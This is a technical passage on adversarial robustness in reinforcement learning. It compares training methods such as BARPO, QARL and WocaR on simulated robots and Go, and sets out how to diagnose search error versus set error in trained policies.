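Liu and colleagues train a small set of policies and choose among them during use, based on the returns the agent gets. They define regret as the total return of the best single policy in hindsight, against the attacks that occurred, minus the total return the agent collected. Attacks that never happen don't count toward this regret, however harmful they would have been.

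The set should contain only *non-dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. To find a new member, the algorithm trains a policy and an attacker together to maximise the new policy's lead over the best existing one. The attacker looks for conditions that the set handles badly and the new policy could handle well. Both learn by gradient steps, so search errors are still possible.

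During use, a standard method called EXP3 makes the choice:

1. Give every policy the same probability.
2. Draw a policy, run it for a whole episode and record its return.
3. Raise the probabilities of policies with high estimated returns, correcting for how often each has had a turn.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With K policies, T episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode against the best policy in the set is at most 2H√(K log K / T). For five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is 20% of the highest possible return. Lowering it to 5% takes about 12,900 episodes. The set may also lack a good policy for the attack. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems require a set of at least 2ᴴ policies to come close to the best return against every attacker.

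Five were enough for good results on simulated robots. The table compares them with WocaR, a strong earlier defence, both without an attack and under the strongest attack tested.

| Robot | Five policies, no attack | WocaR, no attack | Five policies, attacked | WocaR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker2D | 6,319 | 4,156 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 | 6,032 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
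| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

The set of policies scored higher in every comparison here, though its leads under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the variation between episodes. On Walker2D it scored more than 2,000 points above WocaR without attack and more than 3,000 above it under attack, so WocaR's lower return without attack did not come with better protection. Sets of three policies did almost as well as sets of five. On Ant, the method also kept a higher average return than the earlier defences when attacks were intermittent. Training took about twice as long as it did for those defences.

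The method needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy. Belaire and colleagues object in the counterfactual-error paper that a self-driving car can't adapt after a catastrophe. The method requires many similar episodes, a measured return after each one, and failures that the system can survive. A warehouse robot that sometimes drops a parcel might meet these conditions, but a helicopter would not, because EXP3 starts by drawing every policy equally often, including those that crash under the attack it faces.

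## Can an adversary limited to plausible disturbances still make a policy too cautious?

An adversary limited to plausible disturbances can still make a policy too cautious, because training may miss the best policy even when Φ is chosen well. The remedies described so far mostly change which disturbances the objective includes and how much weight each gets. The agent still improves by gradient steps, which can stop at a policy that is robust but performs poorly.

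### When robustness should cost nothing

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, by Li, Lv and colleagues, studies agents that receive false readings of their state. In its theory, the adversary may replace a state only with a reading for which the best action is the same. For example, a driver whose speedometer is off by 1 km/h should still brake at a red light.

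Under this condition, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy. Let θ\* be the policy that always takes the best action for the reading it gets. False readings never change its actions, so its return under every adversary in Φ equals its nominal return. No other policy has a better worst-case return, because a policy's worst-case return is at most its nominal return, and no policy has a higher nominal return than θ\*. Solving the max-min problem exactly would therefore not reduce nominal return. The set error of θ\* is also zero, whichever of these readings are plausible.

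In practice, max-min training greatly reduced performance. Li and colleagues used PPO to train four simulated robots, with and without an adversary that falsifies the robots' sensor readings. They ran each method 17 times and reported the median policy. The table's last two columns give the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Nominal, ordinary training | Nominal, max-min | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, max-min |
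|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The experiments don't quite match the theory, because the adversary could choose any reading within a fixed distance of the true one, and nothing guarantees that the best action is the same across that range. Robustness may therefore require part of the loss. But it can't require most of it, because another method, described below, found policies for all four robots with much higher nominal returns and higher returns under the worst of the six attacks.

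The earlier bound on the gap between the best policy and the chosen one assumed that training picks the policy with the highest estimated worst case. Without that assumption, the gap has a third part:

p(θ\*) − p(θ̂) = [estimate for θ\* − estimate for θ̂] + [search error of θ̂ − search error of θ\*] + [set error of θ\* − set error of θ̂]

The first bracket is the shortfall of the outer maximisation. It can be large even when every search error and set error is zero.

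### How the adversary creates a trap

Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that state 2 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | −0.45 | 30% |
| 1 | b | −0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | a | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | b | 0.50 | 1% |

State 2 is the better state, and action a takes the agent there and keeps it there. Always choosing a is the best policy, with a return of 1.03 averaged over the two starting states. Always choosing b returns −0.65. The adversary can report either state at any time, but this does not harm an agent that always chooses the same action.

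If the agent starts by always choosing b, ordinary training can easily reach the best policy. The agent first chooses a more often in state 2, where a carries no extra penalty. Once it chooses a there more than about 78% of the time, a becomes worthwhile in state 1 as well.

If the agent never chooses action a in state 1 but chooses it 10% of the time in state 2, its nominal return rises to −0.62. But the adversary can swap the readings, so that the agent sometimes chooses a in state 1 and never in state 2. The return then drops to −0.82, and the next update moves the policy back towards always choosing b.

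The agent can make the swap harmless by raising both probabilities together, but this lowers its return at first. The return falls to −0.94 when both probabilities are 34%, and does not rise back above −0.65 until both reach about 63%. Every continuous path between the two policies includes a drop at least this large, because the larger of the two probabilities must pass through 34%, where the adversary can hold the return to −0.94 or less.

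Always choosing b is therefore a local optimum of the max-min objective, though not of the nominal return. If an agent gets stuck there, its whole loss of 1.68 comes from the outer maximisation, and none comes from search error or set error. In Li and colleagues' test, training ended at a low-return policy from about a third of the starting policies.

They propose that the same thing happens to the robots. The worst-case return m(θ) is close to the nominal return for robust policies and far below it for fragile ones, so the adversary creates valleys of low worst-case return between the robust policies. Ordinary training can pass through fragile policies to reach a better one, but max-min training tends to stop before it reaches them.

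The robot experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because a strong adversary may also slow learning. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, max-min training reached a nominal return of 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary training. That looks more like a failure to learn to walk than like caution.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that max-min training approaches a stationary point of m(θ), where the gradient is zero. After K updates, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

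4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2C²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is the difference between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return at the start of training, and L bounds how fast the gradient of m can change. C bounds how much the agent's gradient changes when the adversary changes. The first term shrinks as training continues, and halving it takes four times as many updates.

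The second term comes from using an approximate adversary, and more agent updates don't reduce it. The number δ measures how far the adversary is from its own stationary point. To first order, no permitted change to a reading would lower the agent's estimated value by more than δ.

The remaining constant, μ, comes from assuming local strong convexity. This means that the estimated value, as a function of the false reading, curves upwards by at least μ everywhere in the permitted set. Such a function has only one minimum, so an adversary that has almost stopped improving must be close to the worst reading.

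The earlier walker example, with its two valleys, violates this assumption. The return curves downwards between φ = −0.58 and φ = 0.58, and the adversary stuck at φ = 0.930 has δ = 0 but a search error of 0.998. The theorem therefore allows local optima only in the agent's problem, although real training can also have them in the adversary's. Even where the assumption holds, a small gradient shows only that the agent has almost stopped improving, and its policy may still be poor.

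### BARPO: an adversary that changes behaviour

Li and colleagues propose Bilevel Adversarially Robust Policy Optimization (BARPO) as a remedy. In each state, its adversary picks the reading that most changes the agent's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, instead of the reading that minimises the return. The agent then maximises its return under those readings. Neither adversary can affect a policy that acts the same on every permitted reading, so in theory the best policy is the same against both.

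In the two-state problem, the BARPO adversary always swaps the readings, whether or not this harms the agent. An agent that always chooses b can then improve by choosing a more often when the reading is "state 1", because it gets that reading in state 2. Training is then as easy as ordinary training, only with the labels exchanged, and it leads to the best policy.

In the same example, the worst policy chooses a in state 1 and b in state 2, with a nominal return of −2.09. Swapping the readings makes it choose b in state 1 and a in state 2, which raises its return to 0.23. BARPO's training score would therefore overstate this policy's worst case by 2.3.

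Li and colleagues justify the KL objective with a theorem about adversaries that use gradient steps to lower the return. For small changes in behaviour, such an adversary does harm at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes. But BARPO's adversary doesn't take those steps, so the theorem doesn't show that that adversary's readings do harm.

The full version of BARPO also trains on the ordinary objective, with a weight κ on the adversarial part. Li and colleagues tested max-min training with the ordinary objective added in the same way. Each cell below gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under the six attacks.

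| Robot | Max-min + ordinary | BARPO alone | BARPO + ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,997 / about 1,090 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | about 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Only BARPO outperformed max-min training on both measures for every robot, though its gain under attack on Hopper was only about 4%. Adding the ordinary objective to max-min training was enough to restore most of the lost nominal return, so BARPO isn't needed for that. Its advantage was clearest under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant, where its returns were more than twice as high. BARPO also beat the best of three earlier defences under the worst attack, by between 4% on Hopper and 154% on Walker2d.

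### Making the adversary gradually more rational

A designer can also start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) let the adversary make mistakes at first. It chooses each push with a probability proportional to exp(−Q/τ), where Q is the agent's expected return after that push and τ is the temperature. If two pushes lead to returns of 0 and 10, the adversary picks the more harmful one 73% of the time at τ = 10 and 99% of the time at τ = 2. At very high temperatures, it pushes at random.

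Their algorithm, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), repeats three steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from a distribution that starts out high.
2. Train the adversary and then the agent at these temperatures.
3. Move the distribution a limited distance towards zero, as long as the agent's estimated return stays above a set threshold.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated tasks. The table shows the change relative to training without an adversary. The first column gives results for each finished policy against a newly trained adversary, and the second gives results with no adversary but with changes to properties such as mass and friction.

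| Method | New adversary | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises with the agent's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |

RARL's policies did worse against a new adversary than policies trained without an adversary. Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose strong forces and suggest that these kept the agents from learning. In one task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a side wind. RARL settled on a poor policy, while QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg and walk with the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

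The two methods that raised the force gradually did worse than RARL against a new adversary, so starting with small forces isn't enough by itself. A weak adversary that pushes in the most harmful direction gives the agent different experience from a strong one that pushes at random, but the experiments don't show why the strong, random one worked better.

Randomness doesn't always make a task easy, either. In the two-state problem, if the adversary reports a random state at every step, the agent chooses action a equally often in both states on average. It faces the same valley, so always choosing b is still a local optimum. If the adversary instead falsifies only 10% of the readings, even in the most harmful way, the agent can improve without crossing the valley. The best way to weaken an adversary therefore depends on what keeps the agent from improving.

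### Letting the agent estimate the adversary's strength

A policy trained against an adversary of fixed strength has to behave the same way in calm and rough conditions unless it can tell them apart. In *REFORMA*, Hsu, Meng and colleagues train drones to recognise the difference. Their adversary blends its own action into the drone's, as in Tessler and colleagues' second version, with a share that varies between 0 and 1.2% from one episode to the next. A second network learns to summarise the current conditions from the last 300 steps, including the actions the drone chose and those it executed. The policy uses this summary to adjust its behaviour.

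The table gives returns without disturbance and average returns under learned attacks. ROLAH, which uses a group of adversaries, and RARL both trained at a fixed strength of 1%.

| Method | Hover, calm | Hover, attacked | Gate, calm | Gate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| RARL | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| ROLAH | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| *REFORMA* | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

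*REFORMA* did best under attack, including at a strength of 1.5%, which is above its training range. The results are weaker evidence that it cures excessive caution, because the other adversarial methods were hardly cautious. In calm conditions, their returns were at most 0.05 below those of ordinary training, with spreads of 0.13 to 0.23. When the drone had to fly through a gate, all three adversarial methods scored slightly higher in calm conditions than ordinary training did.

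### Anticipating the adversary's reply

In a *Stackelberg game*, one side moves first and takes the other's reply into account. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build this into the agent's gradient. The usual gradient treats the adversary as fixed, whereas theirs adds a term for its expected reply:

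dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (dφ/dθ)(∂R/∂φ)

With the earlier return φ² − θ² + 4θφ, alternating best replies grow without limit. The adversary's best reply is φ = −2θ, so dφ/dθ = −2. The full gradient is therefore (−2θ + 4φ) − 2(2φ + 4θ) = −10θ. It doesn't depend on φ, so following it leads the agent to the solution at zero for any current value of φ.

The extra term vanishes at a smooth minimum of R, so it matters only while the adversary is still adjusting to the policy or when the adversary has an objective other than R. The term uses only local slopes and curvature, so it can't correct for an adversary at the wrong local minimum. It also requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

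Huang and colleagues do give the adversary a different objective. It maximises

−wR + (1 − w)V\*

where V\* is the best return any agent could get under the same disturbance, estimated by training another agent. A weight of w = 1 gives max-min training, and w = 0.5 gives regret.

In tests on a simulated lunar lander whose engine commands the adversary could delay by up to ten steps, agents were robust at w = 0.4 and 0.5, fragile at 0, and too cautious at 0.6 and 1. The change just above 0.5 probably occurred because the adversary began to score higher in hopeless environments than in solvable ones. Suppose every agent gets −100 in a hopeless environment, while in a hard but solvable one the agent being trained gets 50 and the best possible agent gets 100. At w = 0.5, the adversary scores 0 in the hopeless environment and 25 in the solvable one. At w = 0.6, it scores 20 and 10. There were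 probably many hopeless environments, since every method scored poorly with delays of more than four steps.

With w held at 0.5, the Stackelberg gradient made training more stable than the usual gradient did. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) applies the same idea to teams of agents. It argues that anticipating the attack makes the training problem smoother, and that the resulting policies perform better under light disturbances than those from ordinary adversarial training.

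### Adversarial training can raise the nominal return

Adversarial training often lowers nominal return, but not always. In Pinto and colleagues' tests, RARL scored higher than ordinary training on Walker2D, and ROLAH did the same on Hopper. In Li and colleagues' tests without an attack, BARPO and all three earlier defences had returns between 3,254 and 3,684 on Hopper, compared with 3,081 for ordinary PPO. On Humanoid, max-min training with the ordinary objective added reached 6,035 and BARPO reached 6,615, compared with 5,227 for PPO.

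One reason may be that ordinary training also stops at local optima, and an adversary can push the agent out of some of them. Another may be that a fragile policy can fail even without an adversary. Over 50 episodes on Hopper, the standard deviation of returns was 638 for PPO and 20 for BARPO. If small differences in starting posture make a robot fall, a steadier gait raises its average return even without disturbances.

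### When a weaker adversary helps

Training against a weaker adversary helps when the resulting policy also performs better against a strong one. Among the methods compared with max-min training, only BARPO met this standard on all four robots. QARL met it when compared with RARL. The benefit should be greatest early in training and on unstable systems, where, as Zhai and colleagues observe, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Starting with a weak adversary gives the agent time to learn basic control.

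In other cases, weakening the adversary raises the training score or the nominal return but makes the policy more fragile. Li and colleagues' tests of the weight κ show this for BARPO. Each cell again gives the nominal return and the lowest return under attack.

| Robot | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 / 749 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 3,843 / 3,436 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 439 | 5,557 / 1,413 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

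On Ant, reducing κ from 1 to 0.1 raised the nominal return by 11% and cut the return under attack by 84%. A designer who looked only at the nominal return would choose the more fragile policy.

Permanently lowering the adversary's maximum force removes disturbances from Φ, some of which may be plausible. A curriculum avoids this only if the adversary eventually reaches full strength. QARL lowers the temperature only while the agent's return stays above the threshold. On a hard task, training may therefore end with an adversary that still makes many mistakes, which would make the final training score too high.

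## How can one tell which error a trained policy has?

The score at the end of training is the return under one adversary, so it can't show whether a more harmful adversary exists. A tester can learn more by freezing the policy and placing its worst case between two numbers. The return under any permitted attack is an upper bound on m(θ), the lowest return over the adversary set Φ. A calculation that gives the adversary at least as much freedom as it really has produces a lower bound, L. For any permitted attack φ,

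L ≤ m(θ) ≤ R(θ, φ)

The search error of that attack is therefore at most R(θ, φ) − L.

Suppose an operator needs a worst-case return of at least 1,000. If an attack cuts the return to 800, the policy fails the requirement. If the lower bound on the return is 1,100, the policy meets it, even if stronger attacks are found later. But if the strongest known attack leaves a return of 1,500 and the lower bound is 200, the worst case could be anywhere between them. The attack may be weak or the bound may be loose, and one can't tell which from the size of the gap.

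The bracket limits only the search error. Set error shows up only when the policy is compared with another, as with Crouched in the earlier outdoor robot example.

### Interval bounds

To get a lower bound for an adversary that falsifies readings, a program first works out which actions the false readings could cause. It can do this with interval bounds, which replace each input and computed value in the policy network with a range. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the program uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. It swaps the ends to find the highest.

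Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One hidden unit computes 2x, which ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, and another computes 2x − 1, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. The action is the first minus the second, which is 1 for every x. But interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4, because it combines the low end of one unit with the high end of the other, even though no single reading produces both. This range is *sound*, meaning that it contains every action the adversary can cause, but it also contains many others.

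Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, show how to turn such ranges into a bound on the return. Let A(s) be the set of actions that false readings can cause in state s. The worst-case value of action a then satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Repeating this calculation converges to the exact worst case. If a larger set replaces A(s), the minimum can only fall, so the result is a lower bound.

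The bound can be far too low. If the robot in the example falls whenever its action is below 0.7, the calculation counts a fall that no permitted reading can cause. These errors also accumulate over steps. If loose ranges add a spurious 1% chance of falling at each of 100 steps, the bound on the robot's chance of staying upright is 37%, even if no attack can topple it.

A weak search can also widen the gap by underestimating the worst change. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, compared ways of measuring how much a false reading can change a policy's action probabilities. They found a huge gap between the sound bound and the change detected by ten steps of noisy gradient search. A single step of power iteration, another search method, came closer to the bound. They also found that an error in a widely reused program left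 the gradient search almost without noise early in training. The search starts at the true reading, where the gradient is zero, so without noise it can hardly move.

The same researchers prove another lower bound in a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It limits the difference between a policy's nominal and worst-case returns to

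2rD / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the strongest attack. If r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier of D is 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no difference can exceed 200, and the bound becomes useless once D reaches 1%.

### Certificates for noisy policies

A tester can get a lower bound without analysing the network by adding random noise to every reading. If the noise is large compared with the attack, the attack can't change the distribution of readings much. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the noisy policy earns at least C with probability p when nothing attacks it. Under an attack of total size ε, that probability is still at least

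N( N⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 90% and ε equals σ, the probability remains at least 61%. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses bounds of this kind for many values of C and combines them into a lower bound on the expected return. For a robot that earns either 3,000 or nothing, and earns 3,000 in 90% of unattacked walks, the guaranteed return would be about 1,830.

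This certificate applies to the policy with the added noise, not to the original policy. It also limits the attack over the whole episode, whereas most published attacks are limited separately at each step. On Hopper, attackers can usually change each of the 11 sensor values by up to 0.075. Over 1,000 steps, these changes can reach a total size of about 7.9 by the certificate's measure, the square root of the sum of squares. To keep ε/σ at 1, the designer would have to add noise about 100 times as large as the largest change allowed to any sensor value. A certificate for a small total budget and an attack score for a per-step limit are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

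Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) found in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that training with some risk aversion generally raised certified lower bounds, but adding more eventually lowered them because the policies became too conservative. A low certified bound can therefore come from a fragile policy, an overly cautious one or a loose calculation.

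Some certificates cover less than the whole return because they bound only an action's ordinary value when the current reading may be false. Liang and colleagues object that this ignores later attacks, which can lead the agent into a trap.

### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

WocaR, a method by Liang and colleagues, uses the worst-case calculation during training. A critic learns the worst-case value of each action from recorded trajectories, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values. Liang and colleagues argue that a learned attacker may miss the worst case and make a policy look safer than it is, while WocaR computes a lower bound on the policy's value under attack.

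That is true of the exact calculation, but the critic is a network fitted to samples, so its values may be too high in some states and too low in others. For continuous actions, 50 steps of gradient descent approximate the minimum, and the estimate is too high if they stop short of it. Andam and colleagues report that the original program computes the action ranges for reading errors of at most 0.01 on every robot. Tests on HalfCheetah usually allow errors of 0.15, so the critic estimates the worst case for a much weaker adversary than the one in those tests.

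*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to an adversary that adds a disturbance δ of limited size to each action. The designer sets the limit on δ, so the actions the adversary can cause are known exactly, and the exact calculation gives the worst case itself. In practice, the paper's method, Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration (OA-PI), also uses a trained critic and a gradient search over δ, so its result is an estimate too.

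*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* avoids a separate adversary because the adversary's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both. The method also softens the adversary, in one version with the soft minimum described earlier. For example, if two equally likely readings lead to values of 100 and 90, the soft minimum with η = 0.1 is 93.8, while the worst case is 90. Even an exact calculation would therefore give an upper bound on the worst-case value, leaving aside a bonus for random actions that the underlying algorithm adds.

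| Method | What the adversary changes | Exact calculation | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | Observations | Lower bound | Estimate |
| OA-PI | Actions | Exact worst case | Estimate |
| Symmetric evaluation | Observations | Upper bound | Estimate |

A tester can still use an estimate to find a true bound. Nie and colleagues train a worst-case critic for a frozen policy, use it to choose the disturbance at every step, and measure the return. This return comes from a permitted attack, so apart from sampling noise it is an upper bound on the worst-case return, even if the critic is inaccurate.

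### How much the choice of attack matters

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tested one ordinarily trained Hopper policy under several attacks on its readings, all with the same limit on the error they could add.

| How the attack picks a false reading | Return |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,081 |
| At random | 2,923 |
| To change the action as much as possible | 1,763 |
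| To minimise a value learned for this policy | 756 |
| With an adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 79 |

A tester who tried only random errors would conclude that the policy loses 5% of its return, but it can lose at least 97%. No attack in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* was the strongest on every robot. Sun and colleagues' two-part adversary left the Hopper policy with a return of 823, ten times as much as the adversary in the last row did. On Ant, the two-part adversary did more harm, reducing the return to −3,107, compared with −1,398 for the other.

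Even the algorithm that trains the attacker can change the conclusion. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports a Walker2D policy that scored 4,323 without an attack and 4,101 against an adversary trained with PPO. An adversary of the same kind trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) cut the score to 293. On Hopper, however, an ordinary policy scored lower against the PPO adversary (871) than against the SAC adversary (2,828).

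Attacks on actions differ just as widely in strength. Nie and colleagues tested an ordinary Ant policy that scored 5,548 without disturbance. Random disturbances of the maximum size reduced its score to 4,656. Choosing each disturbance to minimise the ordinary critic's value, which is estimated as if disturbances stop after the current step, reduced it to 3,435. An attack based on the worst-case critic, whose value is estimated as if disturbances continue, reduced it to 719.

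A policy trained with OA-PI kept 2,853 under that last attack. This is a large improvement, but the attack uses the same kind of critic as the training, so it may miss the same weaknesses. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning would be a more independent test.

### Testing each policy against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested every agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. They trained the attackers using 776 combinations of attack type and settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds for each combination.

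They first checked whether a few good attackers would have been enough. They trained six defended agents, attacked each with 432 versions of Sun and colleagues' adversary, and listed the strongest 5% of settings for each agent. The lists had little in common. An attack tuned against one agent can therefore fail against another because its settings don't suit the second agent, which then looks safer than it is.

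The table gives each method's nominal return, then its lowest return against any of the attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
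| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

SA-Reg penalises a policy for changing its action when its reading changes slightly. Radial trains on the least favourable action probabilities within the interval bounds. SA-ATLA trains against Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary, and PA-ATLA trains against Sun and colleagues'. Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return by reweighting walks the agent has already recorded. For example, if an attack would make each of three actions twice as likely, a walk with those three actions counts eight times as much.

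WocaR came last on all three robots. Liang and colleagues had reported that its worst-case return on Walker2D was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, but here PA-ATLA scored 1,624 and WocaR 185. Much of the reversal comes from Andam and colleagues testing each method without the SA-Reg penalty, a weighted version of which is part of Liang and colleagues' full method. In the last row, from the companion paper, adding the penalty raised WocaR's worst score on Walker2D to 4,444. With it, WocaR also beats Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, so Advis's first place among the separate methods doesn't carry over to combinations.

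The ranking also depends on how the tester summarises returns across attacks. In one comparison of five agents, an agent whose return fell to almost nothing under some attacks had a higher mean and median return than one that held up under every attack. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend using the minimum return, or the average return under the most harmful few per cent of attackers. On Walker2D, Advis scored higher than SA-Reg when they averaged over the worst 2% or less, but lower when they averaged over more.

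The right measure for a worst-case guarantee is the policy's lowest score against any attacker. The share of attackers that succeed depends on which settings the researchers included, and adding a hundred badly tuned attackers would raise the policy's average score without changing the policy. A weakness that only 1% of attackers find may not be rare in use.

Even these scores may be too high or too low. Andam and colleagues chose which version of each agent to report by its performance against the full set of attackers. This can make the scores too high, because it favours versions whose weaknesses those attackers happened to miss, which is a case of the optimizer's curse. Sampling noise can make the scores too low, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to fall below the true value. For example, if 2,328 equally harmful attackers were each measured over 1,000 episodes, and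 returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,500, the lowest average would be about 165 points below the true one. Measuring the strongest attacker again on new episodes removes this downward bias.

The attacks took about 1,382 processor-hours for each method and robot. A smaller search may often be enough to reveal a serious weakness. In a test with one type of attack, random samples of up to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but they came closer as the sample grew. A random sample of 59 settings has a 95% chance of including one of the strongest 5%, but all 59 can still miss a weakness that this type of attack can't exploit.

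### Go programs that kept losing to new adversaries

Search error is unusually easy to see in the board game Go. Every legal sequence of moves is a plausible disturbance, so the adversary set matches the plausible set and there is no set error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The adversary played Go badly but led KataGo into serious blunders.

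Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games, so a tester who used only those adversaries would have called it robust.

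Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from an early version of the original one, without access to the programs from earlier rounds. It won 81% of its games against the final program when that program used 512 search steps per move, enough for superhuman play. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. The program was harder to beat with more search, but the last adversary from the training sequence still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 steps per move.

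Programs from three of the middle rounds had looked safer because the adversaries trained to beat them did poorly, but the last adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs were no more robust than the final one, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck in local minima.

KataGo's developer used another defence, adding positions from known attacks to the program's training. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary using a different kind of attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 search steps.

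### A diagnostic procedure

A tester can combine these methods to find out what went wrong in training.

1. Freeze the policy. Record its nominal return and its training score, which is the return under the last training adversary.
2. Train new attackers on Φ, using several types of attack, more than one learning algorithm, and settings tuned to this policy. Measure the strongest again on new episodes.
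3. Do the same with attackers limited to the plausible set P.
4. Train a comparison policy against an adversary limited to P, with the same learning algorithm and amount of training.
5. Attack the comparison policy just as thoroughly, on both sets.

If the training score was 35 and the strongest new attack in Φ lowers the return to 12, the search error was at least 23. If no new attack does more harm than the training adversary, the search error may still be large, unless a sound lower bound on the return is close to the training score. If an attack from P does more harm than any found in Φ, the tester can check whether Φ permits it. If so, the search over Φ was too weak. Otherwise, Φ leaves out a plausible attack.

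The earlier outdoor robot example shows how the results fit together. It had four policies, a hard-to-find gust that really occurs, and an impossible gust. Here Balanced is the comparison policy, and the attackers find the true minimum. The table gives the lowest return over each set.

| Trained policy | Φ includes impossible gust? | Training score | Lowest, Φ | Lowest, P | Balanced, Φ | Balanced, P | Diagnosis |
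|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | 70 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | Search error |
| Crouched | Yes | 30 | 30 | 36 | 5 | 60 | Set error |
| Braced | Yes | 35 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 60 | Both errors |
| Crouched | No | 36 | 36 | 36 | 60 | 60 | Agent stuck |

Crouched appears twice because set error and a stuck agent can lead to the same policy. When Φ includes the impossible gust, Crouched is better than Balanced over Φ, so the objective favours the wrong policy. When Φ contains only plausible disturbances, Balanced is better over Φ, so an agent that learns Crouched has failed to find the best policy for its objective.

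The comparison policy needs the same scrutiny as the original. If its training had missed the hard-to-find gust, the comparison policy would have been Fast, and a tester who compared only nominal returns would think Crouched needlessly cautious. New attacks would show that Fast does much worse in plausible weather, so some of Crouched's caution provides protection.

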